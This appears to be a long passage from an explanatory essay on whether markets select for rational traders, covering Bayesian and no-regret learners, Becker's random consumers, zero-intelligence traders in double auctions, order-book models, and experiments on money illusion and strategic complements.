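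*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models a growing economy in which even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with badly wrong beliefs to take over. Most of this research assumes that people value their consumption separately in each period and add up the results. Borovička (2020) drops this assumption and finds that people with right beliefs and people with wrong ones can coexist forever, even if their preferences are identical.

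Yan also calculates that when investors differ only in their beliefs, selection works but is extremely slow. The coin market helps to explain why. Suppose that the yearly return on shares has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that an investor makes the large mistake of expecting an average return of 9 per cent when the true average is 5. If returns follow a bell curve, the relative entropy of this error is 0.02 per year, the same as the 60-40 trader's loss per round. An investor with logarithmic preferences who makes this error and starts with half of the wealth would typically still have about 12 per cent of it a century later.

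The economist Thomas Norman cites work by Leonid Kogan and colleagues, beginning in 2006, which shows that irrational traders can affect prices even if they do not survive. Even a trader with little wealth can greatly change the price of a claim on a rare event. Suppose that a disaster has a chance of one in 10,000, and that a pessimist with 1 per cent of the wealth bets a tenth of it on the disaster. If everyone else bets the true probability, the price of the claim on the disaster is about 11 times what it should be. In the simple market, this effect disappears as the pessimist's wealth shrinks to nothing, but it can persist in the economies that Kogan and colleagues studied.

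### Regret and survival

Most of the traders described so far never change their minds, but when traders do learn, selection depends on how they learn. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* shows that among Bayesians who all eventually discover the truth, those who have to estimate more quantities learn more slowly, and the market drives them out. Selection can also favour one mistake over another. *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses* (Muraviev, 2012) describes a market in which a trader who wrongly dismisses a useful signal as noise outlasts one who relies on it too much.

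Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos compare Bayesians with the learning algorithms that computer scientists usually study, which do not need a list of models. Computer scientists judge these algorithms by their regret, which is how much worse a learner has done than the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. In the market for claims, regret after T rounds is

R(T) = maxₐ Σ ln a(sₜ) − Σ ln aₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the state that occurs in round t, aₜ is the learner's bet in that round, and each sum runs over all T rounds. The first sum uses whichever fixed bet a would have earned the most. If 60 of 100 tosses land heads, the best fixed bet is 60-40, and someone who bet 50-50 throughout has a regret of about 2. Even a trader who knows that the coin is fair has an average regret of about one half, however long the market runs.

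The best fixed bet in hindsight is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two traders. The logarithm of their relative wealth therefore equals the difference between their regrets plus a constant for their starting wealth. So a trader survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount.

Computer scientists call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per round goes to zero. This is a much weaker requirement than survival, because total regret can keep growing. For the best of these algorithms, total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, even if the states follow no fixed probabilities. But logarithmic regret is not enough to survive against a Bayesian whose list of models is finite and includes the truth.

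The Bayesian's success has a simple proof. A Bayesian who bets their beliefs always has the same wealth as someone who divided their money among the models at the start, in proportion to their initial probabilities, and bet each share separately according to its model. If the Bayesian gave the true model a probability of one third, the share bet according to that model alone is always worth a third of the wealth of a fully informed trader who began with the same total.

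| Learner | Growth of regret | Wealth relative to a trader who knows the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian whose finite list includes the truth | Bounded on average | Never falls below a fixed fraction |
| No-regret algorithm with logarithmic regret | Like ln T | Falls like a power of 1/T |
| No-regret algorithm with square-root regret | Like √T | Falls exponentially in √T |
| Bayesian whose finite list omits the truth | Like T | Falls exponentially in T |

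One no-regret method for the coin is to bet the share (h + 1) / (n + 2) on heads after seeing h heads in n tosses. If exactly half of the tosses land heads, this learner has 12 per cent as much wealth as the 50-50 trader after 100 rounds and about 1.3 per cent after 10,000. By then its bets are almost perfect, but it cannot win back what it lost while learning.

The Bayesian's advantage comes from having a finite list of possible coins that includes the true one. A Bayesian who starts by considering every possible coin also has logarithmic regret, and vanishes against one with such a list. If the coin is fair, a trader who has always bet 50-50 out of habit does as well as anyone can. As with the lamp workshops that all charged $12, we cannot tell from a trader's survival how they arrived at the right bet.

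### Small flaws in an ideal reasoner

A Bayesian whose list omits the truth, even narrowly, does much worse. As evidence accumulates, they become certain of the model on the list that is closest to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair and the list contains only 60-40 and 30-70. Giving the 60-40 model a weight of two thirds would produce a perfect forecast, but the Bayesian eventually drops the other model and bets 60-40 forever. Regret then grows by about 0.02 per round. Easley and colleagues prove that any no-regret learner eventually takes all of this Bayesian's wealth.

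This can take some time, because a trader with a small fixed error loses less at first than one who has to learn from nothing. In the coin example, the 60-40 trader stays ahead of the no-regret learner for about 100 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the learner typically has tens of millions of times as much wealth. A trader who always bets 51-49 would stay ahead for about 24,000 rounds, which is more than 60 years at one bet a day but less than seven hours for a program that bets every second.

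Easley and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the true odds were 70-30. The closest model on the Bayesian's list was 80-20, while a no-regret learner had the true odds among its options. The Bayesian held at least half of the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but over a million rounds the no-regret learner ended up with almost all of it.

Errors in reasoning can be as damaging as errors in the list. Easley and colleagues consider a Bayesian who has the right model but in each round gives slightly too much weight to either the newest observation or earlier beliefs, with equal probability. These errors average out to zero, but they keep the Bayesian from ever settling on the truth.

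Suppose the error is 10 per cent. In some rounds the Bayesian multiplies the accumulated evidence by 1.1, and in others by 0.9. One round of each leaves 99 per cent of it, so the Bayesian typically loses half of the accumulated evidence roughly every 140 rounds. Their beliefs keep shifting with recent tosses, and their regret grows in proportion to time. Any learner that settles on the truth eventually drives them out of the market.

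An almost ideal reasoner can therefore do far worse in the long run than a cruder one that keeps correcting itself. This is a problem for the argument that real traders are close enough to Bayesian for the ideal model to predict who survives. But these results only concern what happens eventually. If a near-Bayesian trader makes very small errors in handling evidence, they will remember so much of it that they are nearly always confident in the right model, and their losses may be too small to matter over the life of any real market.

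### Two ways to make a Bayesian more robust

Even a flawless Bayesian can fail if the world changes. Suppose a coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time for 2,000 rounds and then only 25 per cent of the time, and the Bayesian has both models on the list. After the change, each new round typically removes only as much evidence for the old model as an earlier round added, so the Bayesian needs about another 2,000 rounds to consider the two models equally likely. As with Winter's firms, success under the old conditions leads to worse results under the new ones.

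Easley and colleagues propose a remedy. After round t, the learner updates as usual, adds 1/t² to the probability of every model and rescales. This keeps the learner from practically ruling out any model. In the example, the neglected model would still have a probability of about one in four million after 2,000 rounds, and the learner could recover in about 30 rounds. The additions shrink fast enough that, if the world never changes, they do only a bounded amount of total damage to the learner's accuracy, so the learner still survives against a fully informed trader. But the remedy works only if the new conditions match a model already on the learner's list.

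Their other method handles a list that may omit the truth. The learner bets as a Bayesian while simulating a no-regret algorithm, and switches permanently to the algorithm if the Bayesian bets fall too far behind. The threshold for switching grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds, so when the list includes the truth, bad luck almost never causes a switch and the learner keeps the Bayesian's advantage. Regret per round still goes to zero when the list omits the truth.

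This guarantee is less reassuring in a market where losses compound. Suppose the market will last a million rounds, the coin is fair and the Bayesian's list contains only 60-40 and 30-70, with equal probabilities. By the formula for the threshold, the learner would switch after about 280,000 rounds, when it would already have lost practically all its wealth relative to the algorithm it was simulating. A lower threshold would limit the damage but cause more unnecessary switches.

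These results all assume that traders are too small to influence prices deliberately and that they repeatedly bet their accumulated wealth. Automated systems also compete in advertising auctions and online shops, where each round's earnings often just add to a total. Easley and colleagues note that a slow learner in these settings may earn less than its rivals every day without being driven out, unless its past earnings determine how much it can spend in future.

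## Markets of random traders and the work done by trading rules

Selection takes time because bad decisions have to cost somebody money before they become rare. In 1962, the Chicago economist Gary Becker described how a market could look rational immediately, without anyone learning, copying or going out of business. Budgets limit what people can buy, and those limits change when prices do.

### Shopping at random

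Suppose a household spends exactly $60 a month on bread and cheese. At $2 a loaf, it can buy anything from no bread to 30 loaves. If it chooses at random, with every split of the money equally likely, it buys 15 loaves on average. If the price rises to $3, it can buy at most 20 loaves, and its average falls to 10. The average falls because the household can no longer afford the larger amounts of bread, even though it didn't look at the price or try to save money.

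In general, a household with income I that chooses between two goods in this way buys on average

I / 2p

of a good with price p. Peck (2006) points out that a household that maximizes its satisfaction could have the same demand curve, if its preferences lead it to spend half of its income on each good. The splits don't have to be equally likely either. If the household spends an average share α of its income on the good, it buys αI / p on average, which also falls as the price rises. Becker considered households that act out of habit as well. According to Peck (2004), these try to repeat their earlier purchases whatever happens to prices, and market demand curves still slope downwards.

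Like Machlup's theory of prices, this claim is about the aggregate. In the bread example, any one household has a one in three chance of buying more bread the month after the price rise than the month before. But if 10,000 households choose independently, their total purchases are practically certain to fall.

Becker meant to defend standard theory against critics who doubted that people are rational, by showing that its market predictions would hold even if the critics were right. His result also weakens the evidence for the theory. In a passage reprinted on the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, he accepted that households also behave "as if" they were irrational, since the main evidence supports both descriptions equally well. In *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, Ivan Moscati and Paola Tubaro conclude that the as-if defence is weak when judged against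 Becker's own model.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi notes in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) that economists infer people's well-being from their purchases by assuming that people choose what they value most. If households choose at random, the demand curve still slopes downwards, but a household that pays $3 for a loaf may not want it, so the purchase doesn't show that the household is better off.

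The size of the response to a price change can also distinguish the random model from a maximizing one. In the random model, doubling the price of any good halves the average amount households buy. Real households cut back much less on salt than on restaurant meals. A maximizing model can account for this by assuming different preferences, but the random model can do so only if households start spending a larger share of their income on salt just when its price rises.

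Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in 1962. Langlois (2009), in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, recounts that Kirzner found a hidden assumption of rationality in Becker's argument, because Becker's consumers respond to prices that somebody else has set. Econlib summarizes the point as saying that at least some people must change prices on purpose for a market to reach equilibrium. Thirty years later, economists tested this by letting random traders set the prices.

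### How a double auction works

The test used a market that economists had already studied extensively with human traders. In a continuous double auction, buyers can post bids and sellers can post asks at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes the usual laboratory version. The experimenter gives each buyer a value for the good and each seller a cost. Buyers earn their value minus the price they pay, and sellers earn the price minus their cost. Nobody knows anyone else's value or cost, but everyone can see the best current bid and ask and all past prices.

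Suppose one buyer values a lamp at $10 and another at $6, while one seller has a cost of $2 and another a cost of $8. An auction might go like this:

1. The $8 seller asks $11, and the $6 buyer bids $3.
2. The $2 seller asks $7. This is now the best ask, because it is lower than $11.
3. The $10 buyer bids $5, which replaces $3 as the best bid.
4. The $10 buyer raises the bid to $7.50. This is above the best ask, so the two trade at $7, the price of the earlier quote.
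5. The auction cancels all remaining quotes, and the other two traders can start again.

The $10 buyer has earned $3 and the $2 seller $5, so the gains from trade are $8. The other two cannot trade without one of them losing money. The same trade happens in competitive equilibrium, at any price between $6 and $8.

Vernon Smith published the first experiments of this kind in 1962. One of them had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with an equilibrium price of $2 and an equilibrium quantity of six. In the first trading period, they made five trades, all below $2, starting at $1.70 and $1.80. Over the next four periods, prices and quantities moved steadily closer to equilibrium, although no trader had enough information to calculate it. Later experiments got the same result with as few as three to five traders on each side.

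### Traders without intelligence

A course at Carnegie Mellon University gave reason to doubt that Smith's result came from the intelligence of his traders, who were people trying to make money. Sunder (2023) describes the course in *The importance of structural rationality*. Many people had blamed computer trading for the stock market crash of 1987. Shyam Sunder was sceptical and taught a class in which students first traded with each other by keyboard and then wrote programs to trade for them. The students wanted Sunder to enter a program too, so he and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that posted random prices. A market of 12 copies of this program realized about 99 per cent of the possible gains from trade, as much as the students had. Gode and Sunder suspected a mistake in their software and spent months looking for it.

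They called these programs zero-intelligence traders, because they don't learn, remember or plan. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, compared two versions with business students. Unconstrained traders chose any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability. The others obeyed a no-loss constraint, so buyers chose random prices up to their value, and sellers chose random prices from their cost upwards. The programs traded for 30 seconds per period and the students for four minutes. Gode and Sunder repeated the comparison in five markets with different values and costs, and found the following allocative efficiencies, in per cent:

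| Market | Random traders, unconstrained | Random traders, no-loss constraint | Human traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| 2 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 48.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| 5 | 86.0 | 97.1 | 90.2 |
| Average | 78.3 | 98.7 | 97.6 |

The constrained programs did slightly better than people on average, but only because of the fifth market. In the other four, people were ahead by an average of less than half a percentage point. The constraint made a much larger difference, raising efficiency by about 20 points on average and by nearly 50 in the fourth market. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and doesn't depend on traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

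The four-person lamp market helps explain these figures. Unconstrained traders will eventually accept almost any deal, so all four end up trading. The total gains are then the two buyers' values minus the two sellers' costs, whoever trades with whom. This comes to $6, or 75 per cent of the best possible result. How much an unconstrained market wastes therefore depends on how much the extra trades lose, which can differ greatly from one market to another.

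The no-loss constraint prevents the $6 buyer from trading with the $8 seller, since no price suits both. But it allows the $10 buyer to trade with the $8 seller and the $6 buyer with the $2 seller, and these trades also produce only $6. The total gain therefore depends on who trades first. Suppose asks can go up to $12, and all four traders post random prices at once, repeating this until the highest bid meets the lowest ask. The $10 buyer and the $2 seller then trade first 79 per cent of the time, because they have the widest ranges of acceptable prices. The average efficiency is 95 per cent.

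### Three ways to waste gains from trade

In later work, Gode and Sunder identified three sources of inefficiency: traders may make deals at a loss, they may fail to make profitable deals, or traders who should not trade may displace those who should. The no-loss constraint prevents only the first. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example of the inefficiency that can remain. Five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If they pair off in that order, every pair gains 1 and nobody loses, but the total gain is 5 when it could have been 15.

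Displacement is less of a problem in an auction because higher bids take priority over lower ones. Suppose a seller has one lamp that cost nothing to make. One buyer values it at $10, and a large crowd of others value it at $5. If the seller gives the lamp to somebody at random, it almost certainly goes to one of the crowd, and half the possible gain is lost. If everyone instead submits one random bid below their own value and the highest bid wins, somebody in the crowd will bid almost $5. The $10 buyer then wins by bidding above $5, which happens half the time, so average efficiency rises to 75 per cent.

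This is the worst case. If the crowd values the lamp at $9, it wins nine times in ten, but each of these wins wastes only $1. If it values the lamp at $1, each win wastes $9, but it wins only one time in ten. Average efficiency is 91 per cent in both cases. If the crowd's value is a fraction b of the highest value, average efficiency is

1 − b(1 − b)

which is never below 75 per cent. According to Sunder, letting sellers post random asks too raises this minimum to 81 per cent. No individual trader weighs the size of a loss against its probability, but the auction produces that trade-off anyway.

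Missed deals become less common when traders can try repeatedly. If a buyer values a good at $1 and a seller can supply it at no cost, their random bid and ask cross half the time in a single round. After five rounds, the chance that they have traded is 97 per cent.

Gode and Sunder's auction gave traders many such chances because it cancelled all outstanding quotes after every trade. They described this rule as a simplification, but LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, showed that it greatly affects efficiency. They simulated 200 constrained random traders who each wanted to buy or sell one unit. Average efficiency was 91 per cent when every trade cancelled all quotes and traders posted new ones, but 50 per cent when quotes stayed in place and each trader posted only one. Nearly all of the additional loss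 came from profitable deals that traders failed to make.

Cancelling quotes also lets in some traders who displace better ones, because it removes old bids and asks that would narrow the range of prices at which the next trade can happen. Displacement caused a loss of 3.5 per cent of the possible gains when the auction cancelled quotes and only 0.8 per cent when it didn't. LiCalzi and colleagues found that an auction can get about the same efficiency by cancelling quotes after only some trades, as long as traders get enough further chances. A person whose ask has attracted no buyers would normally lower it without any help from the auction, and Gode and Sunder's rule gave their programs a crude substitute for this kind of persistence.

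The result also depends on how markets connect. Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder simulated a chain of up to ten markets in which random middlemen bought in one market and sold in the next. Efficiency was close to 100 per cent when middlemen had to pass each unit on immediately, but fell when they could hold inventory.

### Is avoiding losses a market rule?

Gode and Sunder originally described the no-loss constraint as "market discipline", because a market has to stop people from making deals they can't pay for. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the constraint has nothing to do with ability to pay. Suppose a buyer has $50 and values a lamp at $6. An auctioneer can reasonably reject a bid of $60. But the auctioneer could reject a bid of $7 only by knowing what the lamp is worth to the buyer, which is private, or by confiscating all but $6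 of the buyer's money.

Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the constraint is an assumption about traders. Economists call it individual rationality, meaning that people only make trades that leave them at least as well off as before. Since markets with the constraint were efficient and markets without it weren't, they hold that traders' behaviour produces the efficiency, and not the structure of the market alone. As a precedent, they cite a 1975 proof by Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter that if people keep proposing random trades that don't make themselves worse off, they eventually reach an allocation that nobody can improve without hurting someone else. The proof assumes that people can trade the same goods repeatedly, while Gode and Sunder's traders could not resell what they had bought.

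Tubaro agrees that the constraint concerns behaviour but thinks Gjerstad and Shachat overstate how rational it is, because they derive buyers' values and sellers' costs from a model in which people maximize. A trader can refuse to lose money without trying to make as much as possible. For example, a buyer who values a lamp at $10 satisfies the constraint by paying $9.90, even if another seller is asking $4. Tubaro finds the same view of consumers in Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote about demand in the 1840s. Dupuit's consumers never pay more for something than it is worth to them, but they don't always get the best price.

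Tubaro finds a second, less obvious behavioural assumption. Traders in the experiment could buy or sell several units, and the programs had to buy their most valuable unit first and sell their cheapest one first. Dupuit described a household that would pay 50 francs for each of the two hectolitres of water it needs for personal use, 20 for water to clean the house, and only 1 for water to run a fountain. Someone who filled the fountain before having enough to drink would not be acting sensibly. The double auction's rules don't prevent this, so Gode and Sunder had to build the sensible order into their programs.

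Sunder replies that the no-loss condition is so weak that it barely differs from requiring people to be able to settle their debts. This is more convincing for someone who trades repeatedly than for the buyer with $50 and one lamp to buy. A trader who keeps paying more than goods are worth will eventually run out of money, and a bankrupt trader can be excluded without anyone knowing the trader's values. People in auction experiments sometimes bid more than an item is worth to them, so in a 1987 study John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin gave participants a starting balance and removed those who used it up. But this rule removes traders only after they have made losing trades, so it is again a form of selection.

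Gode and Sunder also accepted in their later work that traders need the judgement to avoid losses, which makes their claim narrower but still surprising. Their experiments show that traders who know what a good is worth to them, and refuse to lose money on it, can realize nearly all the gains from trade without trying to maximize anything. Efficiency still depends on how traders behave, since the unconstrained programs did badly. Traders in a laboratory know what a good is worth to them because the experimenter assigns the values. This is harder to know in a stock market, where a share's worth depends on what it will pay in future and what others will give for it.

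### Do random traders find the right price?

Gode and Sunder reported that prices in the constrained markets moved towards equilibrium within each trading period. The programs had no memory, so learning can't explain this. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs tend to trade first, because they can accept the widest range of prices. Those who remain have values and costs closer to the equilibrium price, so later trades take place within a narrower range. At the start of the next period, everyone has new units to trade, and prices are as scattered as before.

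Gjerstad and Shachat deny that this is convergence. They imagine a grain exchange where the first buyer of the morning pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and another $736, until the last trade of the day happens to be near equilibrium, and this repeats every day. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for constrained random traders but only 1.70 for people. The figure for people comes from the sixth period onwards, after they had some practice.

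In a third set of markets, the traders were programs with a simple form of learning, and the median standard deviation was 1.74. These programs look at which earlier bids and asks other traders accepted, estimate how likely each possible price is to be accepted, and choose the one with the highest expected profit. This takes much less intelligence than working out every other trader's strategy. But the programs still learn and seek profit, so the experiment suggests that steady prices require at least some learning and some profit-seeking.

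An experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues (2002) supports this. They immediately replaced every unit that people traded, so units with high values and low costs never left the market. Human traders still converged on a stable price, but random traders did not, because the range of possible prices never narrowed.

Even the average price can be wrong. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that constrained random traders get close to the equilibrium price on average only if supply and demand are roughly symmetric, as they were in Gode and Sunder's markets. Suppose many sellers can each make a lamp for $5, and together they can make more lamps than people want. Competition should bring the price down to $5. But random sellers barred from selling at a loss ask anything from $5 upwards, so the average price must be above $5.

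The same market can still be perfectly efficient. Every buyer who values a lamp at more than $5 eventually gets one, and nobody else does. The price only determines how the buyer and the seller divide the gain. An economist who checked only allocative efficiency would think the competitive model had succeeded, even though the model's predictions of the price and sellers' earnings were wrong.

Cliff and Bruten fixed the problem by adding a small amount of learning. Their "zero-intelligence-plus" trader aims for a profit margin and adjusts it slightly after seeing the latest bids, asks and trades. For example, a seller that sees others trading at lower prices reduces its margin. In simulations, these traders came close to equilibrium in markets where purely random traders did not. Ladley (2012) observes in a review of the field, *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, that this improvement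 makes the results harder to interpret. When random traders reproduce some feature of a real market, strategy can't be the reason, but once the traders learn, their strategies and the auction's rules may both have contributed.

### Where random traders predict better than equilibrium theory

Random traders sometimes predict human behaviour better than the standard model does. When experimenters in the early 1980s introduced price ceilings above the equilibrium price, prices fell, although in theory such ceilings should make no difference because nobody needs to trade above them. Gode and Sunder (2003) found in *Double Auction Dynamics* that random traders reproduce many but not all of these departures from theory. Suppose the equilibrium price is $80 and a seller with a cost of $60 asks a random price up to $200. The average ask is $130. A ceiling of $100 lowers it to $80, so buyers get better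 deals.

Ladley adds that a ceiling has no effect on prices if the experimenter introduces it after human traders have settled into equilibrium. By then, they have learned what price to expect and no longer post very high asks. This fits Sunder's view that the random model describes early trading well and equilibrium theory describes where trading ends up. It also fits Lucas's view that optimizing models describe behaviour after people have finished adapting.

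Real stock markets provide a harder test. Most exchanges keep a list of unfilled orders, called an order book. A patient trader adds an order at a chosen price and waits, while an impatient one accepts the best price already on the list. The spread is the gap between the best ask and the best bid. In Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, both kinds of order arrive at random, and waiting orders are withdrawn at random too. The average spread is then roughly proportional to

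μ / α

where μ is the number of shares per minute in impatient orders, and α is the number of shares per minute that patient traders add at each price. The spread widens if impatient traders use up orders faster, or if patient traders replace them more slowly.

Farmer and colleagues measured these rates for 11 stocks on the London Stock Exchange and compared the model's predictions with what happened. The model explained 96 per cent of the variance between stocks in the size of the spread and 76 per cent of the variance in how quickly prices wandered. The traders were presumably trying hard to make money, but a model of random orders predicted these features without describing their strategies.

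However, the model uses the actual rates at which people placed and withdrew orders. People may place fewer patient orders in a stock because they expect bad news about it, and their reasoning then enters the model through α, the rate of patient orders. The test shows that the order book turns flows of orders into spreads in much the same way whatever the traders are thinking, but not that random traders would have produced those flows.

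Random orders also make prices tend to reverse, a pattern that real markets largely lack. In two early models that Ladley reviews, the typical size of a price change grows with the fourth root of time. In real markets, it grows roughly with the square root over long periods. Over 16 days, a real price therefore typically moves about four times as far as it does in one day, while a price in these models moves only twice as far. Anyone who noticed the reversals could profit by betting on them. Real traders probably make such bets and so remove most of the pattern, which may be part of the reason real prices are hard to predict.

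### What intelligence adds

Intelligence also affects who gets the gains from trade. In 2001, Rajarshi Das and colleagues at IBM held contests in which people and programs traded in the same double auction. The programs used improved versions of Cliff and Bruten's learning trader and of the strategy that estimates which prices others will accept. Cliff reports in *ZIP60* that the programs outperformed the people. In earlier experiments, markets of people and markets of such programs had both been almost perfectly efficient, so nobody could have predicted from those results which would do better in a mixed market. Part of the programs' advantage may have been speed. Prices in the mixed markets also stayed away from equilibrium for much longer than in markets of only people or only programs.

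Wright and Wellman, in *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, looked at the same issue from a single trader's point of view. They started with simulated markets where everyone used some version of random trading and no trader could do better by switching to another version. A program then searched a much wider range of strategies by trial and error and found more profitable ones. So even if a market of random traders is efficient, its members have a reason to become less random, and an economist who assumes they won't change may be wrong about their behaviour and incomes.

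In some markets, efficiency requires foresight. Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox (1996) studied sellers who paid a large fixed cost if they sold anything. A workshop, for example, might have to spend $20 to heat its kiln before it can make any lamps. If it sells one lamp for $8, it loses $12, but if it sells five at that price, it makes $20. The workshop can't avoid losses by checking each price against the cost of one lamp. It has to guess how many it will sell, which depends on how many other workshops heat their kilns. Human traders in these markets realized much less of the possible gains than in ordinary double auctions, and constrained random traders realized significantly less than the humans did.

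Economists can therefore use random traders to check how strongly a correct prediction supports the maximizing model. If households that choose at random also buy less of a good when its price rises, then seeing people do so is little evidence that they maximize. High allocative efficiency in a simple double auction is also weak evidence, because random traders achieve it too, provided that they know their values, refuse to lose money and can try more than once. An economist can be wrong about how people think and still predict these outcomes correctly, but changing the auction's rules may affect the results more than replacing the traders.

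Traders' abilities affect whether prices stay steady from one period to the next, whether average prices are correct when supply and demand are lopsided, and how profits are divided. Traders need very little intelligence to get some of these results. Cliff and Bruten's traders only adjust a profit margin, and Gjerstad and Shachat's only keep track of which offers others accept. Both are much closer to random traders than to the fully informed maximizers of standard theory, yet they avoid most of the pricing errors that random traders make.

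## When individual errors cancel in the aggregate and when they do not

Many of the predictions discussed so far concern totals, such as how much bread 10,000 households buy or how much labour an industry uses. An optimizing model can predict a total accurately even if it is wrong about nearly every household or firm, as long as the individual errors mostly cancel. But errors don't always cancel, and competition may do little to correct them.

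### Errors that cost almost nothing

Suppose a monopolist has no costs and can sell 100 − P units at a price of P. Its profit is

P(100 − P) = 2,500 − (P − 50)²

The best price is 50, which earns 2,500. At a price of 55, the monopolist sells 45 units and earns 2,475. The 10 per cent pricing error reduces profit by only 1 per cent but cuts output by 10 per cent. Buyers' gains from trade fall from 1,250 to about 1,010, a much larger loss than the seller's.

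Profit hardly changes near its maximum. A small pricing error reduces profit in proportion to the square of the error but changes output in proportion to the error itself, so an error half as large costs a quarter as much and still has half the effect on output. In 1985, Akerlof and Yellen used this idea to explain why a change in the money supply can affect output even when everyone expects it. In their model, some firms are slow to change their prices and wages, which costs them very little but has a large effect on the whole economy.

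If demand falls to 90 − P, the monopolist's best price falls to 45, at which it sells 45 units and earns 2,025. If it keeps charging 50, it sells 40 units and earns 2,000. It loses only 1.2 per cent of its profit, but its output falls by 20 per cent instead of 10. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets, where some firms expand hiring and production whenever demand rises. This policy costs them little but can make the whole economy fluctuate.

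Market selection does little to remove errors like these. If many such monopolists in separate towns grew in proportion to their profits, maximizers charging 50 might grow by 5 per cent a year and firms charging 55 by 4.95 per cent. Maximizers who started with 1 per cent of total sales would then need more than 9,000 years to reach half. Among real firms, the link between profit and growth is weaker than this example assumes.

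If half of the monopolists charge 55 and the other half charge 45, each earns 2,475 and their average output is 50, as the maximizing model predicts. If they all charge 55, each still earns 2,475, but average output is 10 per cent below the prediction. Because profits are the same in both cases, selection does not favor either one.

### Offsetting errors and matching them

People also respond to each other's errors. If one firm produces too much, the price falls and its rivals usually do best by producing less. Economists call actions like these strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements if an increase by one person gives others a reason to increase theirs too. For example, a shop can often charge more if its competitors raise their prices.

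Haltiwanger and Waldman studied what happens when some people anticipate others correctly and some don't, in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (1985) and *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (1989). They found that the less rational group has a disproportionately large effect when actions are complements.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a fraction s of sellers charge e dollars too much. The others correctly anticipate the average price, and each does best to change their own price by b dollars for every dollar that the average moves. If the average price is A dollars above equilibrium, the mistaken sellers contribute se to this error and the rational ones contribute (1 − s)bA, so

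A = se / (1 − (1 − s)b)

If a fifth of sellers charge $10 too much and the rest don't respond, the average price is $2 too high. If b is 0.9, a seller's most profitable price rises by 90 cents for each dollar the average rises, and the average ends up $7.14 too high. The rational sellers know that the others are mistaken but still charge $6.43 too much, because this is the most profitable response. If b is −0.9, their most profitable price falls when the average rises, so they partly offset the mistake and the average is only $1.16 too high.

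A small rational minority can't always correct the total by offsetting other people's errors. If four fifths of the sellers are mistaken, the average is still $6.78 too high when b is −0.9. It would be only $1.60 too high if b were −20. Few shops would respond that strongly, but a trader with plenty of money might.

### Price adjustment in the laboratory

Fehr and Tyran (2001), in *Does Money Illusion Matter?*, tested whether a few people's mistakes can slow price adjustment across a whole market. In each period, participants in groups of four chose a price from 1 to 30. Their earnings depended on their own price and the average price of the other three, and the best price was higher when the others charged more. After 20 periods, the experimenters cut the money supply by two thirds. This lowered the average equilibrium price from 18 to 6 without changing what anyone could earn in real terms.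 Everyone learned of the cut before choosing their next price.

Some participants saw their possible earnings in real terms. Others saw nominal amounts, which they had to divide by the other players' average price to find the real value. People with money illusion treat a larger nominal amount as a larger real one, and they may resist cutting their prices. To measure how common money illusion was, Fehr and Tyran also had some participants play against three computers that always gave the best response. These participants knew in advance how the computers would respond.

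| Payoffs shown | Opponents | Average price above equilibrium just after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Computers | 0 |
| Nominal | Computers | 2.0 |
| Real | People | 3.1 |
| Nominal | People | 7.1 |

In *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (2005), Fehr and Tyran describe a price-setting experiment in which some participants saw their payoffs in nominal rather than real terms. In one period, nominal payoffs raised prices by only 0.4 when participants played against computers but by 5.2 when they played against other people. Most participants could solve the problem on their own, but they expected others to keep prices high, which made it profitable to do the same. Groups with nominal payoffs lost about half of their income while prices were out of equilibrium.

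Their next experiment compared complements with substitutes. In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction* (2007), 76 students in Zurich played for 30 periods in groups of four. Halfway through, the experimenters halved the money supply, and the average equilibrium price fell from 25 to 12.5. Both versions of the game had the same equilibrium and the same penalty for an error of a given size. The only difference was whether a participant did best to raise their price when the others raised theirs (complements) or to lower it (substitutes).

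| After the cut | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Average price in the first period | 6.6 too high | 1.2 too low |
| Periods in which prices differed significantly from equilibrium | 8 | 0 |
| Participants choosing exactly the equilibrium price in the first two periods | 23% | 67% |

In both versions, participants responded well to the prices they expected, so the difference came from their expectations. In the first period after the cut, they expected prices 8 units too high under complements but less than one unit too high under substitutes.

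Fehr and Tyran also simulated groups in which three players expected last period's average price to continue and the fourth correctly predicted what the others would do. Prices reached equilibrium in the third period after the cut under substitutes, but not until the eleventh under complements. When all four players expected last period's average price to continue, prices took until the twelfth period to reach equilibrium in both versions.

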